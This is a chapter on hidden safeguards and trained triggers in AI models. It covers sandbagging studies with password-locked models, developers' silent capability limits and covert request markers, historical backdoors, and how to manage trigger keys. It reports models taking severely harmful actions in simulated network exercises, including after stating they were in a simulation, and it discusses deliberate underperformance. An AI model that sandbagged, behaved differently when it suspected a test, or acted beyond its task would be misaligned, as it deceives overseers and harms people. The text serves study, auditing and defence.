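
Reminders helped only briefly. When Anthropic inserted a message limiting the task to the named systems, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs. If the message came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. A safety cue in the text, including a shutdown phrase, could lose its effect in the same way, which is another reason to enforce limits in software.

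In a simulated version of one such exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were correct, it is hard to predict what they would do on a real network.

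### Password-locked models

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It is hard to study because testers rarely know what a model could do if it tried. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding known abilities themselves. They trained each model on two kinds of answer:

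$$y\sim\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{strong}}(x) & \text{if the prompt contains the password}\\ \pi_{\text{weak}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ is a model that is good at the task and $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ is a much smaller, worse one. Without the password, the locked model looks incompetent. The researchers could then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the result with the model's performance with the password.

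Fine-tuning on good answers was very effective at recovering the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked the model's ability in others too, even when each subject had its own password. This supports El Feghali and colleagues' point that a key in the prompt is weak protection once others have the weights.

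Recovery was less reliable when the researchers had no good answers to show the model. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability. Rewarding correct answers worked for code but less well for maths, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. Testers could face the same problem if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of anyone available to demonstrate them.

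Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than the password-locked ones they studied. A password lock can be a simple rule, whereas a model that underperforms in tests would have to recognise from context that it is being tested. They had also just trained the strong behaviour into their models, which may have made it unusually easy to recover, and they didn't try to make the locks resist fine-tuning or jailbreaks. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Most importantly for evaluation awareness, these models respond to a password because someone trained them to, so they provide evidence about how to recover a hidden ability but not about whether a model would hide one without being trained to.

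The UK AI Security Institute has built a harder test, in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Ten detection methods failed to do this reliably. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an introspection adapter to two of these models, 33.0% of the responses described some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform. If one model in ten were deliberately underperforming, one such response would raise the probability that a particular model was doing so only from 10% to about 19%. An auditor should therefore ask many different questions and compare the rate of such responses with the rate for models known to be trying their best.

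## Deciding what to disclose and planning for exposure

A developer can keep three things secret about a safety measure: that it exists, how it works, and the key that operates it. Kerckhoffs's principle says that the measure should be secure even if only the key is secret. Developers often hide more, because an attacker who doesn't know about a measure has no reason to look for it. But once someone notices the measure, the developer has to justify both the measure and having hidden it. Anthropic had to do this twice in about three weeks in the summer of 2026.

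### Claude Fable 5's silent safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Classifiers checked for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Another safeguard covered work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic originally wrote in the system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the document, says the methods included changing the user's request and steering the model. Anyone could therefore learn that the safeguard existed, but a user couldn't tell whether it had weakened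 a particular answer.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) attributes the restriction to concern about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equivalent protections. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's separate reason for not disclosing it. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives.

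The best argument for silence is that it allows a narrower classifier. A visible refusal helps an attacker in the same way as a public watermark detector, by showing when to stop rewording. Someone who gets a weak but plausible answer may not realise that rewording would help, so the classifier can ignore borderline requests that one built to withstand rewording would have to block. Broad classifiers interrupt a lot of legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of realistic coding tasks, Fable 5's visible safeguards handed 20.9% of attempts to Opus 4.8 partway through.

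This argument is weaker when applied to the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. A rival laboratory could also read the system card, and would have the skill to run Fable's code and compare it with another model's. A student with an unusual project would be much less likely to suspect anything.

Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and was appalled that Anthropic would limit his access covertly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. Making the safeguard visible addresses Lambert's complaint but not Howard's.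 Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction, whereas *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* accepts it as legitimate and treats the failure to tell users as the serious mistake.

The critics are right to object to triggers firing without users' knowledge. Users can't report a false positive they can't see, so the developer loses one of its best sources of information about errors. Outsiders also can't check a claim that such errors are rare. Researchers who measured Fable 5's ability at this kind of work would have recorded a weakness that Anthropic had added on purpose, and could easily have mistaken it for sandbagging.

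Goldman reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Most users would probably have had no weakened answers and some machine learning engineers many, because the affected requests would not have been spread evenly. If they had been, a developer who sent 1,000 requests would have had a 26% chance of at least one weakened answer. The estimate applies only to the silent version of the safeguard. In the revised card, Anthropic gives no percentage for the visible version and says only that it should not affect the vast majority of AI development. The company also warned that users might see more false positives, so the old figure may now be too low.

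Anthropic had apologised and announced the change by 10 June, and it revised the card on 11 June. Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now fall back visibly to an Opus model. Developers using the API get a refusal with a stated reason unless they turn on the fallback. The revised description of the safeguard leaves out the silent version, but Anthropic records the change in the card's changelog and discusses the old design in a section on model welfare. Researchers may need that record to know which version they tested.

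### The markers in Claude Code's prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on the user's own computer and can read files and run commands. At the end of June, outside developers found that it had been hiding information in the prompts it sent to the model. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) explains the mechanism from the program's code.

The check ran only if the user had set Claude Code to send requests through a server other than Anthropic's. It then recorded whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, whether the server's address was on a stored list, and whether the address contained a keyword associated with a Chinese AI laboratory. According to *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026), the list had 147 entries, including Chinese technology companies and many services that relay access to Claude.

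Claude Code encoded three yes-or-no facts in the punctuation of the line that gives the model today's date. It used two date formats and four apostrophes that look almost the same, which made eight combinations, one for each possible set of answers. Each request could therefore carry information that Anthropic could read and users would probably never notice.

A person in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic sent no marker, while a person in Paris who used a listed reseller did. Several headlines that described this as tracking Chinese users were therefore only partly right.

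The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, who called the markers an experiment. They were meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers.

This measure had no real key. Claude Code scrambled its lists of addresses and keywords, but the same program contained the value needed to unscramble them. Thereallo points out that a serious adversary could defeat the check by changing the time zone or the server's name. Anthropic had a reason not to disclose the marker, since resellers would remove it if they knew about it. But the measure would therefore stop working once anyone described it, and every user had a copy of the program to examine.

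#### When the markers began and ended

Shihipar dated the experiment to March, but the first version reported to contain the markers came out on 2 April. He may have been counting work before the public release. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that US export controls imposed on 12 June may have prompted the measure, but they could not have done so if it was already in use in April.

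The reported removal dates also differ. Shihipar promised to remove the markers completely in "tomorrow's release". 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, dates that release to 1 July, while 杨 dates it to 2 July, probably because late on 30 June in California it was already 1 July in Beijing. Anthropic's *v2.1.197* release notes, dated 30 June, mention only a new model, so they don't settle the question. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, reported on 6 July that the markers were gone. The most likely removal date is therefore 1 July in the United States, about three months after the markers first shipped.

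#### What the secrecy cost

*Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 July Alibaba listed Claude Code as high-risk software and banned it. Belanger quotes an internal memo that gives "back-door risks" as the reason. Lost trust may not have been the only reason, because Anthropic had recently accused Alibaba of distilling Claude on a huge scale, and Alibaba also risked legal trouble if its staff broke Anthropic's terms. But the markers gave Alibaba a security reason it could state openly.

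Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious, but thought hiding it made Anthropic's other privacy claims harder to believe. The company could have sent the same information in a documented field and mentioned it in the release notes. Resellers could have removed that field, but they could also have defeated the hidden version. Malwarebytes noted on 7 July that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of what happened.

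Shihipar also said that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the markers "for a while". So for some of those three months, Anthropic was risking its users' trust for little benefit. Setting an end date at the start and naming someone responsible for it could have prevented this.

### Clipper and Juniper

Hidden or secret mechanisms have gone wrong before in communications security. In 1993 the US government publicly announced the Clipper chip but kept its cipher classified. The chip would encrypt telephone calls but let the authorities decrypt them with legal permission. The government planned to split each chip's key between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent an access field from which investigators could recover the key for that call. The receiving chip would work only if the field passed a 16-bit check.

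Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the check was too short. A random field would pass once in 65,536 ($2^{16}$) tries, and finding one that passed would take about 42 minutes on a prototype device with a related chip. With such a field, callers could use the government's encryption without giving investigators access. Blaze needed neither the secret keys nor the classified design. The government had invited a small panel of outside experts to study the cipher, but the weakness was in the protocol around it.

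Juniper, which makes network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in the software for its NetScreen firewalls. One change affected Dual EC, a random number generator that helped create encryption keys. Dual EC uses a constant, and whoever chooses it can pick one that lets them predict the generator's output. An intruder had replaced Juniper's constant in 2012, probably to decrypt customers' private network traffic. The firewalls kept working normally, and Juniper took about three years to notice.

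An intruder may take over an existing mechanism by replacing its key, as happened in Juniper's case. The developer should therefore keep a signed record of each approved key and model file, and regularly compare it with the keys and files in use.

The analogy with AI models fails in two ways. Blaze could calculate the chance of passing the Clipper check from the check's length, but the chance that a wrong phrase activates a learned trigger has to be measured. Investigators could also find the altered constant in Juniper's software by comparing versions, whereas ordinary training changes a vast number of a model's weights, so comparing two versions might not reveal a trigger.

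The harm is different too. A secret way into encrypted calls or network traffic exposes messages that the senders thought were private, including any that an eavesdropper recorded earlier. A company that hosts a model can already read the prompts, so a hidden safeguard mainly changes the answers people get. The Claude Code markers were closer to the older cases because Anthropic used them to collect facts about users' computers and connections without telling the users.

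### What to publish

To decide what to publish about a measure, a designer can ask whether it would still work if a newspaper described it tomorrow. A signed stop command would still work because its security depends on the signing key, but the Claude Code markers would not.

The developer should disclose that a measure exists, what it can do to a user, and how to challenge a mistake. If the measure changes an answer, the user should see a notice at the time, because few people will find a paragraph in a system card of more than 300 pages. Details such as a classifier's threshold can stay confidential if auditors can examine them. The key should always stay secret. The Claude refusal test string showed that publishing a working signal is safe only if the software also checks who sent it.

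A developer may occasionally have a good reason to hide a measure's existence, such as an investigation into stolen accounts. It should set an end date for the secrecy, tell an auditor at the start, and publish a report afterwards. Even then, it should not silently weaken the model's answers, because people may act on them.

### A list of triggers and their holders

A developer can't respond to a leak if nobody remembers where the key is. It needs a register of every trigger, including experiments, with an entry for each that records:

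- what the trigger does, and whether it is in the weights, the server, the user's software or the output;
- who holds the key, including contractors and automated systems;
- every model copy, log and backup that contains it;
- who is responsible for it, when it ends, and what users have been told;
- how to replace the key and how to switch the measure off.

The keys themselves belong in a separate, encrypted store. Otherwise, anyone who stole the register would get every key at once.

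### Replacing a key

The cost of replacing a key depends mainly on where the check happens.

| | Key checked by software | Phrase trained into a hosted model | Phrase trained into released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer changes | A stored value | The model | The model, in a new release |
| Likely time | Minutes | Days, mostly for testing | No end date, since old copies stay in use |
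| The old key | Stops working | Works until the old model is offline | Works on every copy already downloaded |
| Tests needed | The new key works and the old one fails | Activation, misactivation, bypass and general ability | The same tests, plus persistence |

The times are rough estimates. Training can be the quickest part, as it was for the instructional fingerprint. The new model then needs the full set of tests, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the trigger.

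The developer should keep a copy of the model from before it learned the first phrase and train the new phrase into that copy. If it adds the new phrase to the existing model instead, both phrases may work.

If the server adds the phrase after a user logs in, as in the hospital example, the developer can cancel a leaked login without changing the model, and needs to retrain it only if the phrase itself leaks.

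For a planned replacement, the server can accept both the old and the new key for a few days so nobody loses access. After a leak, it should reject the old key at once. A developer should practise a replacement before the measure goes live, because the practice run may show that an old program still depends on the key.

### Signs of a leak and the power to act

The most useful alarm detects an event that should never happen in normal use. If the trigger is a phrase of ten random tokens that only the server adds, it should never appear in anything a user types. A chance match is practically impossible, so a single match justifies an investigation. The alarm should also detect long pieces of the phrase, since part of a trigger can be enough to activate the hidden behavior.

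Decoy keys can show where a leak came from. The developer puts a different random phrase, which unlocks nothing, in each place that might leak, such as a contractor's settings or an old backup. If one of these phrases turns up in a request, the developer knows which place to investigate. Other signs are less certain, such as restricted answers going to users who aren't logged in or a series of requests that differ by only one token, so they need alert thresholds based on normal traffic.

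The register should name the person who may act on an alarm, and a deputy. For an access key, the engineer on duty should be able to block restricted answers without waiting for a meeting. Restoring access should require two people, because a mistaken or dishonest employee could do more damage by restoring it than by blocking it. For a refusal trigger, the owner should choose a safe fallback in advance, because switching the trigger off may restore service during an attack but also removes a protection.

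### Confidential access for auditors

Outside auditors can check a measure that the developer doesn't want to describe in full. They need the register, records of when the measure activated, and the training records, since tests of a finished model may miss an undeclared trigger. They also need a copy of the model without the trigger for comparison. The developer can let them test the real model through a server that adds the trigger phrase without showing it, so that no one else learns the phrase through the audit.

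The Clipper panel shows why auditors need a broad enough task. They should examine the server, the logs and the people with access as well as the trained behaviour. They should also be free to publish whether the measure does what the developer claims, even if they have to leave out how it works.

If a measure has to stay secret for a time, the developer can still create evidence that it described the measure honestly from the start. It writes a description $d$, chooses a long random number $r$ and publishes

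$$c=H(d,r)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly find a different description that gives the same code, and the random number $r$ prevents people from testing guesses about $d$. When the secrecy ends, the developer publishes $d$ and $r$, and anyone can recalculate $c$. A match proves that the developer has not changed the description since it published the code, but the auditor still has to check that the description was true and complete.

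### One leaked key, step by step

Suppose a medical publisher hosts a model that answers general questions from the public and detailed questions about drug doses from subscribers. The model is trained to give the detailed answers when the prompt contains a secret phrase, which the server adds after a subscriber logs in. A contractor then posts a log file on a public support forum without noticing that it contains complete prompts, including the phrase.

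On Thursday at 10:00, an alarm goes off because the phrase has appeared in a message from someone who has not logged in. By 10:10 the engineer on duty has redirected all requests without a login to an older model that never had the dosing training. She does this instead of filtering out the phrase because a fragment or a respelled version might still work. Subscribers keep their access, and the public still gets general answers.

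The publisher then searches its records back to Monday. Searching for the phrase alone would miss people who used only part of it, so the staff also look for every detailed answer sent without a login. They find 340, which went to nine network addresses. The publisher can't take those answers back, so a pharmacist checks whether any could be dangerous without professional advice. The forum deletes the log, but the publisher assumes copies exist. It informs its auditor and subscribers the same day, without repeating the phrase.

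The engineers train a new phrase into the copy of the model saved before the first phrase was added. They then ask the new model 3,000 restricted questions with the old phrase. At the 0.27% bypass rate that Li and Kim measured for direct medical questions, the model would answer about eight of these without any phrase, so the engineers also ask the same questions with random phrases of the same length. If the model answers clearly more questions with the old phrase than with the random ones, it still responds to the old phrase and is not ready. The engineers repeat the comparison with pieces of the old phrase.

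The register lists one more copy of the old model, at a university that helped to test it. The publisher asks the university to delete the copy but can't verify the deletion. The publisher has to assume that anyone with both that copy and the leaked log can unlock the dosing answers.

The new model passes its tests the following Wednesday. The publisher changes its logging software to remove the phrase before saving a prompt, and publishes the dates, the cause and the number of answers released. It also has to decide whether to send the public back to the locked model. The older model, which has no phrase to protect, has served the public for six days. If its answers were good enough, the publisher could leave it in place and retire the trained lock.
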